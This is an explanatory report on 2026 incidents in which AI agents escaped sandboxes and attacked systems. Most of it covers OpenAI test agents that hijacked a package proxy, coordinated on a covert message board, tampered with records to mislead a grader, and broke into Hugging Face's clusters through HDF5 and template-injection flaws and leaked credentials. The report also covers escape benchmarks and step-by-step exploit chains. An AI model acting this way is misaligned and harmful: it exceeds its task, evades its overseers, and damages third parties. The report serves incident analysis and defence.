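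The operators pretended to work for security companies and told Claude it was taking part in defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked routine and gave them to several copies of Claude. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as exploiting a flaw, using stolen credentials and deciding which data to take. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a server-side request forgery flaw, writing an attack and testing it. A person then took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve it. Once inside, the agent looked for internal services and metadata services. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source software.

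Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of requests that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Outsiders cannot easily check that figure because the report named no victims and included no technical traces. The agent sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to verify its results.

The second case is better documented. On 10 May 2026 the security company Sysdig recorded an attack on an internet-facing copy of marimo, a program for writing and running Python code in a browser. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, explains that a flaw in marimo gave the intruder a command line on the machine. The intruder began searching for credentials within 30 seconds and found two for cloud services. One gave access to Amazon's storage service for secrets, which held a login key for a gateway server. On that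 server the intruder found the password for an internal database and copied its structure and full contents in under two minutes.

The intruder sent the requests to Amazon through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs customers' small programs at many points on Cloudflare's network. Twelve requests came from 11 addresses in 22 seconds, and the eight logins to the gateway server came from six addresses, so a defender who counted requests from each address would have seen almost nothing unusual. Sysdig put the whole attack at under an hour, although its published times run from 18:23 to 19:32, including a 48-minute pause. The intruder copied the database less than six minutes after first using the stolen cloud key.

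Clark argues that a language model chose the steps after the break-in as it went along. The commands included a planning note in Chinese meaning "see what else we can do", they arranged their output so that another program could easily read it, and passwords found in one step turned up in the next. Clark accepts that a well-made script could show any one of these signs, but finds the combination convincing. He also argues, less convincingly, that a model guessed what one database would contain, because the intruder copied a table of credentials from it although nothing on the server identified the database. The intruder had asked the database for a list of its tables eight seconds earlier, and may have read the table's name there.

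In Clark's view, agents mainly reduce the work such attacks take, since nobody has to write a script for each target. The credentials left on one machine were enough to reach the next, and no step of this intrusion required a new flaw or a sandbox escape.

### How often models break out

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) measures how well AI models can break out of containers, using 18 tests built at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. Each test gives the model a command line inside a container, usually with administrator rights. The researchers tell it to get out and read a file on the host, but not which weakness they have left open. Four tests concern Kubernetes, eight the container software and its settings, and six the kernel. The "host" is a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the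 container is still confined.

The first results covered models released in 2025, which made five attempts at each test. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of their attempts, and smaller models in less than a fifth. The large models usually succeeded when the weakness was a misconfiguration. They succeeded in 40 percent of attempts at the middle level of difficulty and in none at the two hardest levels. Many attempts cost about a dollar, and success rates rose steadily as the researchers gave the models more computation.

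Within two months the researchers had to update the paper, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved every test at least once. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the newer models had 40 times as much text to work with. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding, typically because the model's own attack had broken it. Such a crash may only delay an intruder who has a supply of fresh sandboxes.

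These tests measure whether a model can find and use a known weakness without supervision, not how often a model would escape from a container with current software and careful settings. Still, the models found four routes that the researchers had not planned. Two of these routes used default login details that the researchers had left on the virtual machine, another careless setting of the kind that real operators leave behind.

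Virtual machines have sometimes failed to contain attackers too. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in August 2026, after the Hugging Face intrusion, in which an engineer asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber to break out of an ordinary virtual machine on a Linux computer. The model first attacked a recently published flaw in the host's kernel, which froze the computer without a clean escape. After an update, it got out by combining two flaws in the networking software that were already public but still present in the engineer's version of Linux. The engineer then installed the newest version of the virtual machine software, and over roughly 12 hours the model escaped again, using three previously unknown flaws and one that the engineer's Linux distribution had not yet fixed. Against Firecracker, which has fewer devices to attack, it froze the computer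 but did not get out. This was one engineer's test with limited time, but it suggests that having fewer devices makes escape harder.

### ExploitGym

Most flaws first show up as a crash, and to escape a sandbox an intruder has to turn the crash into control of the program. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark of this ability. The team came from several universities and research institutes, with contributors from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

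The benchmark has 898 tasks based on real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs such as video and encryption software, 185 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each task, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the fix. It must build an attack that runs code with rights it should not have, and prove it by reading a newly generated secret that it could not otherwise access. A second AI agent then reads the record to check that the model used the assigned flaw. The kernel tasks come closest to a sandbox escape, because the model's process starts under tight restrictions and must exploit a flaw in the kernel to get past them.

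With standard defences switched off and two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 120 and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other model solved more than 15. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, which include placing a program's code at unpredictable addresses in memory so that an attacker doesn't know where it is. The defences stopped most of the attacks, but Mythos Preview still solved 45 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 21, of which eight were in the kernel. The two-hour results understate what Mythos Preview can do, since it was still solving new tasks when the researchers gave it six hours.

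The models often used flaws other than the ones they were assigned. GPT-5.5 obtained the secret in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different flaw. Usually it had come across a more useful one nearby. In rarer cases, a model judged the assigned flaw useless and searched the software for another. The benchmark does not count these as successes, but anyone relying on a sandbox should, because an escaping agent can use any flaw it finds.

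The researchers had to switch off the companies' safety filters to get these results. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress, and in 88 percent of tasks the filters stopped it before it ran any commands. Measuring this ability therefore means giving an unfiltered model a sandbox and telling it to break into something. OpenAI was using ExploitGym in the tests that led to the July intrusions.

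## May to 9 July 2026: how OpenAI's test agents reached the internet

OpenAI ran ExploitGym in the same research environment where it trained new models. By July 2026, agents there had been bypassing the network restrictions for weeks, mainly through one shared server. They first did so during training tasks unrelated to computer security.

### One package proxy for many sandboxes

The container for each training or test run usually held a command line, Python and a way to install software. OpenAI set the network rules to suit the task. Some runs had no internet access, while others could read web pages through WebCache, an internal service that fetched them under central controls. Containers had to install software through a package proxy, an installation of JFrog's Artifactory that OpenAI ran on its own machines. The proxy kept a copy of each package it downloaded, which made the system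 more reliable.

The proxy's job was to supply software, but it was also part of the boundary around the sandboxes. The ban on internet access held only as long as the proxy fetched nothing but packages. An agent that could use server-side request forgery to make the proxy fetch any address also had internet access. The connections from the container to the proxy and from the proxy to the outside would still have been permitted.

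The proxy also linked the sandboxes to one another. OpenAI gave many runs the same credential, which let agents store files as well as download them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, add that Artifactory does not try to separate its users' activity, so an agent could see which packages other agents had fetched. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI let them examine records of the July incident. The shared credential also could not show which model had done what, which OpenAI wanted its network controls to do.

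### Notes in the proxy

OpenAI traced the earliest file that an agent wrote to the proxy to 20 April. The behaviour that led to the July incident began on 8 May, a day after OpenAI started training a new model by reinforcement learning. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent an impossible task, which was to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive without internet access. After a long search for another way, the agent tried to make Artifactory fetch the documents. The attempt failed but accidentally left a file in the proxy.

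On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that its sandbox could not reach. It worked out that an agent in another sandbox might have the file, and wrote a note to the proxy: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this one while exploring the proxy, and began to leave their own. The notes grew into a message board, which the agents could use with the shared credential, without exploiting a flaw.

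On 13 May, a third agent needed the same protein file, and this one could use WebCache. After several searches failed, it guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and searched there, using an access token that a Hugging Face user had already exposed publicly. Two months later, agents stuck on ExploitGym tasks also turned to Hugging Face and leaked tokens.

The notes outlasted the containers because they were stored on the proxy, a separate machine. Any later agent that listed the proxy's files could read them. Runs that should have started from nothing could therefore begin with methods that other agents had spent hours finding. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) similarly warns that even a leftover upload credential can become "an effective shared memory space between agents".

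In one of the first press reports, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, Satter, Seetharaman and Cai wrote for Reuters in late July that an agent had left notes "apparently for future versions of itself", with instructions for getting free of OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI said the story contained several inaccuracies but did not list them. In OpenAI's later technical report, the first note was a request to agents already at work elsewhere. However, later models could also read the board. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI began training a model on 11 June that it described as highly persistent, and this model had access to the messages earlier ones had left. Willison's account is based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

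### Indirect internet access on 26 May

On 26 May, agents first got server-side request forgery to work, partly by using information from the message board. Artifactory then fetched outside content for them.

The same evening, agents in another research workload found a way out through WebCache. They collected six Hugging Face tokens that users had exposed publicly, and used them to create a repository and then a small application on Hugging Face's Spaces. The application forwarded web requests to other sites, which gave the agents their own proxy on the public internet. They first used it to search Google for a file they had failed to download. A lookup service that OpenAI provided had also let agents publish things, which gave them a less restricted route out. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this episode with the July intrusion.

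In June the agents also directed the forged requests at Artifactory itself. On 12 June Artifactory contacted its own internal interface for an agent and returned the response. Such interfaces often trust any request from the same machine, so this kind of flaw can expose functions that an outsider could not reach directly.

An internal OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around 26 May, but the runs continued.

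### Administrator control and the rebuild

The agents that took over Artifactory on 26 June were working on ExploitGym. That morning, some of them shared their forgery methods on the board. In the evening, the agents found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed credentials, which let them turn the ordinary shared credential into an administrator's. The Dutch government's cybersecurity centre classes the flaw as weak validation of refresh tokens, which programs use to replace expiring credentials (NCSC-NL, 2026).

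Within about 20 minutes the agents had created two administrator accounts, which would have kept working if somebody had cancelled the first credential. They then installed plugins, small programs that extend Artifactory, and by 29 June they could run commands with the rights of the Artifactory service. This gave them lasting control of the application, but not yet of the machine it ran on. They also used the board to share credentials and command results.

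A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run, but they did not stop it. The agents kept sending so much traffic that Artifactory stopped working late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, OpenAI's staff found the unauthorised accounts and plugins and took the server offline.

A new, empty copy of Artifactory came online early on 6 July, so the old messages were gone. OpenAI also removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the kinds of request agents could make. It reported the flaw to JFrog the same day and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

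The agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, when one of them reached the public bug tracker of an open-source project. The rebuilt proxy had been running for less than 47 hours. The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined had started about three hours before the agent reached the tracker.

Removing the shared credential did not shut the agents out, partly because the new server still accepted some requests from anyone. They could create folders in the proxy's store without logging in, and they wrote their messages in the folder names. On 9 July they also obtained year-long access tokens from Artifactory without identifying themselves, although their attempts to become administrators again failed at first. ToolsLib (2026) lists eight flaws in Artifactory that JFrog fixed in a single release and credited to OpenAI's findings. JFrog warns in its release notes that some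 of the flaws can be combined into a critical attack when anonymous access is on. Anonymous access is off by default, and JFrog advises against it for servers in real use, but the agents' tokens suggest that OpenAI had it on.

The agents also used other flaws. JFrog points out that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, and calls the speed of patching the leading factor in security. But patches fix only reported flaws, and the agents got out again through a zero-day.

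A third reason is the model's training. Most agents in the July runs used the persistent model, which OpenAI had trained while the old message board existed. OpenAI later reviewed its training records and found that agents had sometimes used improvised channels to work together, and that the training had reinforced this. Emptying the server removed the messages but not the model's tendency to look for such channels.

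### Escaping the virtual machine

On 9 July an agent working on an ExploitGym task gained full control of the virtual machine that held its sandbox, and a second agent did the same that night. This did not give the agents internet access. When the second agent tried to connect to the outside, OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent got past them by exploiting Artifactory.

Other agents had reached the internet through Artifactory a day earlier. Stronger process isolation would not have stopped them, because every sandbox needed access to the proxy. OpenAI's block on direct connections worked as intended, but it did not cover connections that the proxy made for an agent.

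### The July message board

An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main message board of the July intrusion. After some hours, it concluded that its ExploitGym task was impossible because the target program discarded the data that the assigned flaw affected. It had noticed other agents using the same proxy, so it asked them for ideas by writing its request as a folder name.

OpenAI dates the first entry on this board to 16:01 UTC on 8 July, while the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, date the first message to about 23:00. Both could be right, since PHASEONE10841 created several test folders about seven hours before it used one to send a message. Other agents had started a smaller board earlier that day.

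Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. They agreed on how to address one another and how to send a file by splitting it into hundreds or thousands of folder names. On the morning of 9 July, another agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a compressed file of notes, and the new agent took over the work. It gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, which often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to the new agent.

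The shared board let agents try things that made little sense for an agent working alone. Some deliberately shut down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether the proxy would supply an easier version that other agents had prepared. An agent that did this would probably fail its own task, but the rest would learn from the result. Other agents looked for volunteers that had little of their budget left. Agents also tampered with some records of their own actions to try to mislead an automated grader.

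### What METR and Redwood Research counted

Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Wijk and colleagues. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so only a small minority found the board. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the persistent model, which OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with its cybersecurity filters switched off for the test.

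The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI had planned two days but extended the work when the investigators asked for more complete data. It limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreed scope excluded the events of May, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own clusters and the company's response. Readers therefore depend almost entirely on OpenAI for the early history of the message board. OpenAI did give the investigators one June record that offers some support for its account, the transcript of the agent it believed to be the first to gain administrator access. In it, the agent discovers other agents exchanging messages through Artifactory.

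OpenAI also supplied all the data, which consisted of about 1.2 million entries from the board and some 1,300 transcripts, including the text that the models generated as they reasoned. The investigators could not question the persistent model or search OpenAI's systems themselves. To test how complete the transcripts were, they chose 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They estimated from this sample that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the board's activity, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

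The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They caught it making errors and accepting the views of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free computing on OpenAI's models. The investigators acknowledge that they wanted AI companies to keep inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in the report.

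These limits make the figure of 700 attackers less certain than the number of messages. The messages were counted from a copy of the board, and anyone with that copy could count them again. To count the attackers, a person or, more often, an AI model had to decide from a long transcript whether an agent had taken part.

### Tasks that no model had solved

The ExploitGym paper had warned that some of the benchmark's tasks might be impossible. It is not always possible to tell whether a flaw that crashes a program can also give an attacker control of it, and the paper estimates that 30 to 40 percent of the flaws cannot be used in the way the tasks require. OpenAI checked its own results and found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among those 198.

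OpenAI considers the impossible tasks a significant cause of the agents' search for a way out. The May episodes support this, since the agents that first wrote to the proxy also lacked something they needed. But the 93 percent figure probably overstates the effect of impossibility alone. Agents that cannot solve their task continue until their budget runs out, so they have far more time to explore the proxy and find the board than agents that succeed and stop. OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to join. A very difficult but solvable task might have had much the same effect on a model trained to persist.

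The agents' instructions were clear that only the specified flaw counted. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task but did it anyway. Why they chose Hugging Face and what they hoped to find there are still disputed.

### The staging machine

Access through Artifactory was awkward because the agents had to disguise each request as something the proxy would fetch. Their own computer on the internet would let them run programs and open connections freely. They found one at Modal, a company that rents out cloud machines, including short-lived sandboxes.

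One of Modal's customers had put a test application online for CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark. The application compiled and ran any code that people sent it, and it required no login. Modal maintains that nobody breached its platform, and OpenAI agrees. The agents' code ran inside the customer's own container, and no other customer was affected. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told reporters that the customer had allowed "anyone on the internet to use their sandboxes for code execution", according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). OpenAI's report adds that the agents exploited the application to obtain a command line with root access, meaning full administrator rights. The customer probably had not meant to give strangers lasting control of the container.

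The agents used this as their staging machine, storing files on it and contacting other companies' services from it with leaked credentials. They sent results back through public websites. Late on 9 July, agents also found a leaked password for another company's storage service in a public archive of pasted text, and began storing files and attack code in that account.

OpenAI and Hugging Face disagree about when the agents first had root access on the staging machine. Hugging Face's detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), relies on logs the company recovered from the machine. It begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July, and the first command with root access follows at 04:01, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts. OpenAI dates the first code that agents ran there to 08:30, the first confirmed root access to 11:34 and a full interactive session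 to 20:16. Each company reports the earliest trace it found, so the earlier time is more likely to be right unless Hugging Face misread its logs. The earlier time also fits OpenAI's record of the message board, where at 03:32 an agent posted complete instructions for getting into the application.

By about 08:00 that morning, PHASEONE10841 had found a restricted CyberGym dataset on Hugging Face and asked the board whether anyone had credentials for the site. According to the company's summary, which Schneier reproduces, the staging machine had no direct network connection to Hugging Face's clusters. To get in, the agents had to use a public Hugging Face service, and they chose the one that previews uploaded datasets.

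## 11 July 2026: the datasets that exposed Hugging Face's secrets and ran code on its servers

By 9 July the agents had a computer on the internet, but they couldn't upload a dataset to Hugging Face without an account. Some tried to create one, but OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had seen none succeed. They used other people's accounts instead. At 09:41 UTC on 10 July, one agent found 14 users' access tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the tokens gave write access to the platform and posted them on the message board, according to OpenAI.

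Anyone who holds a write token can create datasets in its owner's name. Hugging Face's viewer opens new datasets automatically, so each token let the agents make one of the company's servers open a file they had chosen. The agents had 14 accounts available, so they would have lost little if Hugging Face had blocked one.

38148c, as the agent that found the tokens called itself on the board, also discovered the first successful dataset attack early the next morning.

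### Why the workers followed an uploader's settings

To show a dataset as a table, a worker reads the uploader's settings to find which files to open. The climate researcher might keep one file of readings for training a model and another for testing it, with nothing in either file to show which is which. According to Hugging Face, the settings can name one file, several files or a pattern that matches many.

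Hugging Face's software followed these settings because only the uploader knows how the data is arranged. A mistake in them would normally only break the preview. Because settings describe the data and contain no program, they also seemed safer than the loading scripts that Hugging Face had dropped a year earlier.

The agents tried server-side request forgery by directing a worker to the metadata service, but Hugging Face had guarded against this kind of abuse. Hatagale explains in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that Hugging Face's datasets library rejected the request because the address was not on its list of permitted ones. The security company Elastic also reports that the agents turned to the worker's own files after these attempts failed.

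The list applied only to data the worker fetched over the network. It did not restrict which files the worker could open on its own disk, as noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* points out.

### A data file that pointed to the worker's secrets

HDF5 is a file format for large collections of scientific data. An HDF5 file usually contains both the numbers and a description of how they are arranged, but the numbers can also stay in a separate file, with the HDF5 file recording only where to find them. This feature, called external raw storage, lets people use readings that a laboratory instrument has already written to a plain file without copying them. The HDF5 library finds and reads the other file automatically, with the permissions of the program that opened the HDF5 file.

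The library does not check whether the other file contains measurements. The agent built a valid HDF5 file that listed a private file on the worker's disk as the location of its numbers. It uploaded the HDF5 file at 04:35 on 11 July. By 04:38 a worker had opened it, read the private file and returned the contents as rows in the dataset's preview.

One of the files the agent obtained this way contained the worker's environment variables. Linux exposes a program's environment variables as a file, so a flaw that only let the agent read files was enough to reveal the secrets in them. The agent also obtained the worker's source code, according to the summary of Hugging Face's timeline that Schneier reproduces. At 05:04, 29 minutes after the upload, credentials for Hugging Face and its cloud storage were on the agents' message board.

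In this attack, the worker did its normal job of opening a file, copying some data and publishing it. It ran none of the agent's commands. The check on web addresses did not apply because the worker already had the file.

Accounts differ on where the false location was stored. Hatagale and noze say it was in the dataset's settings, while OpenAI and the format's maintainers say it was inside the HDF5 file. The second account better fits the feature, because HDF5 records the location of external data in the file itself. If that account is right, the settings only pointed the worker to an apparently ordinary data file, and a stricter check of them would have found nothing wrong.

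Other agents reproduced the attack and used what it revealed. In one case, agents used a Hugging Face credential from the board to retrieve more of a worker's environment through the public interface that supplies previews. They couldn't contact that interface directly, so they had a public screenshot service load the data in a web page and return an image. They read a pair of cloud storage credentials from the image and reported on the board that the pair worked. OpenAI also reports that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol used a credential from the board to read ten rows of a protected dataset.

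### Whether HDF5 was at fault

A Black Hat conference presentation about the intrusion called the weakness "the HDF5 vulnerability". The HDF Group, which maintains the format, rejected that description in *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability*. It points out that external storage has been a documented feature since HDF5 1.0.0 in November 1998. In its view, the vulnerability was in a service that opened strangers' files while it had access to secrets.

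Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem. The agent had no permission to read the worker's files, but it got the worker, which did have permission, to read them on its behalf. The HDF5 library has no permissions of its own, so updating it would not by itself have changed what the worker could read. Hugging Face's repair supports the maintainers' argument. According to Heber (2026), the group's executive director, the company changed how its own software handles external references, and the HDF5 library did not change.

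Still, the feature had already caused a similar problem in Keras. Vulners' *CVE-2026-1669* describes how versions 3.0.0 to 3.13.1 followed HDF5 external references when loading a model file, which let an attacker who supplied the file read local files in almost the same way. Developers of at least two major AI tools had therefore overlooked that an HDF5 file might point to other files. Heber accepts that "working as designed" does not settle the matter, and The HDF Group is developing a mode for untrusted files that would refuse such access by default.

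The underlying mistake, treating a file location written by a stranger as ordinary data, does not depend on HDF5 either. On 24 July, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published *CVE-2026-66007* (2026), which describes a separate flaw in Hugging Face's datasets library. Some datasets consist of a folder of files and a table that names each one. The library did not properly check those names, so a malicious dataset could name a file elsewhere on the user's computer. If the user later saved or published the dataset, it would include the private file's contents. INCIBE rated the flaw medium severity.

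### A leak from the worker's memory

At 15:04 on 11 July, agents confirmed another way to get data out of a worker with an HDF5 file. It relied on a heap over-read, an error in which a program reads past the end of a block of memory and returns whatever is stored next to it.

An over-read is usually less useful than reading a file, because the neighbouring memory may hold a password or nothing of interest, and the attacker cannot easily choose which. OpenAI reports that the worker returned a limited segment of memory, and does not link any stolen credential to the over-read.

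The over-read slightly complicates the HDF Group's defence of HDF5. Before OpenAI published its account of the over-read, the group had written that the files in the incident caused no memory error in its library. That is consistent with OpenAI's report on the external-storage files, but OpenAI does not specify whether the faulty code behind the over-read was in the HDF5 library or in other software on the worker. Agents also tested whether an archive file could make a worker write data to places it shouldn't, but OpenAI does not include this in the sequence that led to the first command.

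### A number that the worker ran as a program

The agents were finally able to run commands through a flaw in a different kind of pointer. Some scientific collections consist of thousands of files that would take a lot of resources to copy into one. A Python library called fsspec, which data programs use to reach many kinds of storage, lets the owner write a short descriptor instead, listing the file, starting position and length of each piece of data. Other software can then read the pieces as a single dataset.

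The descriptor can use templates, which are text with gaps for a program to fill in, so the owner of a collection doesn't have to write out thousands of similar entries. Jinja2, a widely used template system for Python, also allows small formulas in the gaps. If the pieces of a collection are all the same length, for example, the owner could write one formula and the software would calculate every starting position.

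But unless the software restricts it, a Jinja2 formula can also call Python's own functions, including those that run other programs. Jinja2 has a restricted mode for text from untrusted sources, but the worker's software evaluated the formula without such protection. According to Hatagale, the agents put their code in a field where the software expected a starting position. When a worker tried to calculate the position, it ran the code with its own permissions.

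This class of weakness is called server-side template injection, and it is common. *CWE-1336*, a page in a vulnerability database run by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), lists 462 cases. In one from March 2026, Giskard Agents, a library for building AI agents, evaluated chat messages as Jinja2 templates without Jinja2's restricted mode. Hugging Face scanned pickle files because their risks were well known, but a field that should contain a number attracts much less suspicion.

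### From the first disclosure to the first command

The first command ran almost eleven and a half hours after the first file disclosure. Much of that time went into looking for a way to run code. After an agent reproduced the HDF5 attack and posted its method, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and began uploading malicious datasets. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90 percent soon joined in, though some may have done so only briefly.

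During the day an agent found that a malicious descriptor could make a worker run a command, but it did not yet run one. By 15:31 agents had built a dataset to do this and were checking whether the viewer was ready to process it. At 16:07 a worker ran the first confirmed command. The investigators attribute that command to an agent called JAN183411, which quickly became one of the attack's main coordinators. The agents then began to move from the worker into Hugging Face's internal clusters.

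In logs that Hugging Face later recovered, activity rose from 1,135 actions on 10 July to 7,677 on 11 July, according to noze, although the second figure includes what the agents did after the first command.

### How Hugging Face's account changed

Hugging Face first described the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. It said a malicious dataset had abused "two code-execution paths" in the company's data processing. One was a loader that ran remote code, and the other was a template injection in a dataset's settings.

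The company's 27 July timeline also describes two ways in, but only the template injection ran code, while the HDF5 attack returned the contents of local files. Elastic treats this as a clarification of the earlier notice. By then, other writers had repeated the earlier notice's version, including SANS Internet Storm Center, which wrote of "two code-execution flaws".

OpenAI's report supports the later version. It states that the agent behind the HDF5 attack ran no operating-system commands, and that the first command ran at 16:07 that day. However, there is little outside evidence about how the agents got in, so the details come from Hugging Face and from OpenAI, which was running the agents. HiddenLayer's *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) examines 510 files that the agents left in two public Hugging Face repositories. The earliest was uploaded just before 17:02 on 11 July, almost an hour after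 the first command, and none of the files show either of the flaws that the agents used to get in.

The correction matters for preventing similar attacks because the HDF5 attack would have worked even on a platform that had removed every program from its uploads, as long as its workers followed external references and could read their own secrets. A loader that ran remote code would have been another case of the old problem with loading scripts, and a platform could have dealt with it by finding and removing whatever still ran them.

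To detect the first stage, Elastic recommends watching for workers that start command lines or download tools, which they rarely need for processing data. Such a rule could have caught the template injection but would probably have missed the HDF5 attack, because the worker read its secrets within its normal process, without starting a new one. When the first command ran, Hugging Face's credentials had already been on the agents' message board for eleven hours.

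## 11 to 13 July 2026: from one worker to Hugging Face's internal clusters

The first command gave the agents control of one worker, with that worker's permissions. They then moved to the node it ran on, to the cluster's stored secrets, and finally to other clusters and Hugging Face's source code. They needed hardly any further software flaws to do this. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026), a reconstruction based on Hugging Face's timeline, argues that the agents never had to defeat an authentication check, because they kept finding credentials that the next system accepted. Delinea sells credential-management software, so this reading suits its business, but OpenAI's account of the same steps largely supports it.

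### Sending commands through public websites

The agents' staging machine could not connect to a worker directly, so later on 11 July an agent wrote a small control program and used the template flaw to make workers download and run it. According to OpenAI, the program checked a public Hugging Face dataset for new commands every five seconds, ran them and uploaded the output to the same dataset. When it started on a worker, it also uploaded details of the machine, some results from the viewer's database and temporary credentials for the node. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

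Because the output was in a public dataset, agents could also use the results of break-ins they had taken no part in. That evening, an agent in a separate test run downloaded four files of workers' output without contacting a worker.

Hugging Face could not easily have blocked this traffic, since publishing data on its own site was part of a worker's job. The main one of the agents' other channels, according to noze, was a public request-capture service. Programmers use these services to check what their software sends over the web. Anyone can create an address, and the service records whatever arrives there. A compromised machine could send its output to such an address for the agents to read on the service's website. They used more than a hundred of these addresses, each only once. They also used sites for sharing text and files, and a relay application on Hugging Face's Spaces when they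 couldn't connect to something directly. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent September 2026 study of the traces the agents left in public, reports that they also carried data out in DNS lookups, as Check Point had done in ChatGPT's sandbox.

The agents could easily switch between these channels because they had designed a message format that worked on all of them. Hatagale explains that each message carried labels for its content type, stream and position in the sequence, plus a check value to detect damage. A program that received a message therefore didn't need to know anything about the website it came from. If one service closed an account or Hugging Face blocked an address, the agents could send the same messages through another service. The criminals who attacked Ray clusters in 2025 needed up to five days to make a similar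 switch.

According to *Agentic AI*, an analysis by the security consultancy ControlPlane, blocking one channel did not stop the campaign, partly because the agents kept starting new sandboxes, which could rebuild their access through other public services. noze points out that lists of suspicious websites would not have helped much either, because these services are legitimate and have good reputations. The agents also disguised much of the traffic, and Hugging Face's first scan found only about a quarter of the secrets it later recovered.

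HiddenLayer found four different command-channel designs among the files in the two public repositories it examined. The agents uploaded 544 files there in less than nine hours. HiddenLayer describes this as the work of one agent, but the overlapping tools would also make sense if many of the attack's hundreds of agents were solving the same problem at once.

### From the worker to its node

Any program in a worker's pod could reach the metadata service and collect the node's credentials. The list of permitted addresses that had stopped the agents earlier applied only to the datasets library, so a command running on the worker could bypass it by not using the library.

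The agents could use the node's credentials to identify themselves to the cluster as the node. Wiz's researchers had done this in 2024 in another Hugging Face service, which had the same weakness as the dataset workers.

A node's identity gives little access on its own. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol obtained a node's identity from a different worker. The cluster let it read information about that node and the worker's pod, but refused its requests for wider lists and for stored secrets.

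Other agents got further by using a node's ability to request service account tokens from the cluster, which it needs in order to supply them to its pods. The agents requested tokens for the storage driver, the component that attaches disks to pods, and received some that were valid for 24 hours. They then used a standard Kubernetes function to list what the driver's account could do. Hugging Face had given it permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster.

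That permission was enough to take over a node because Hugging Face had no admission rule against privileged pods or against attaching a node's disk to a pod. Admission rules make the Kubernetes API server refuse certain kinds of pod no matter who requests them. At 19:53 on 11 July, the agents created a privileged pod with the node's disk attached and gained root access to the node. They then spread pods across eleven nodes and set them up to be replaced automatically if someone deleted them.

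OpenAI describes a different route to root, in which an agent combined the tokens with access to the kubelet (the program that manages the pods on a node) and entered a privileged pod that was already running. Both routes may be real, since HiddenLayer found three independent ways to reach root in the recovered files. A rule against new privileged pods would have stopped the first route but probably not the second.

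Six minutes after reaching root, the agents logged in to the dataset viewer's internal database using a non-expiring password from the worker's environment. Hugging Face's records show that they read from the database but did not write to it or copy it in bulk.

### A secret that held 136 keys

Kubernetes stores passwords and keys in objects called secrets. Between 20:23 and 21:32 on 11 July, the agents read the cluster's secrets, including one that contained 136 keys. Delinea quotes Hugging Face's later statement that "everything that follows, on this day and the next, descends from it".

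Encrypting the stored secrets would not have prevented this, because the API server decrypts a secret for any account with permission to read it. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026) points out that such encryption protects against disk theft. The more important weakness was that Hugging Face had stored many unrelated keys in one object, so anyone allowed to read one could read them all.

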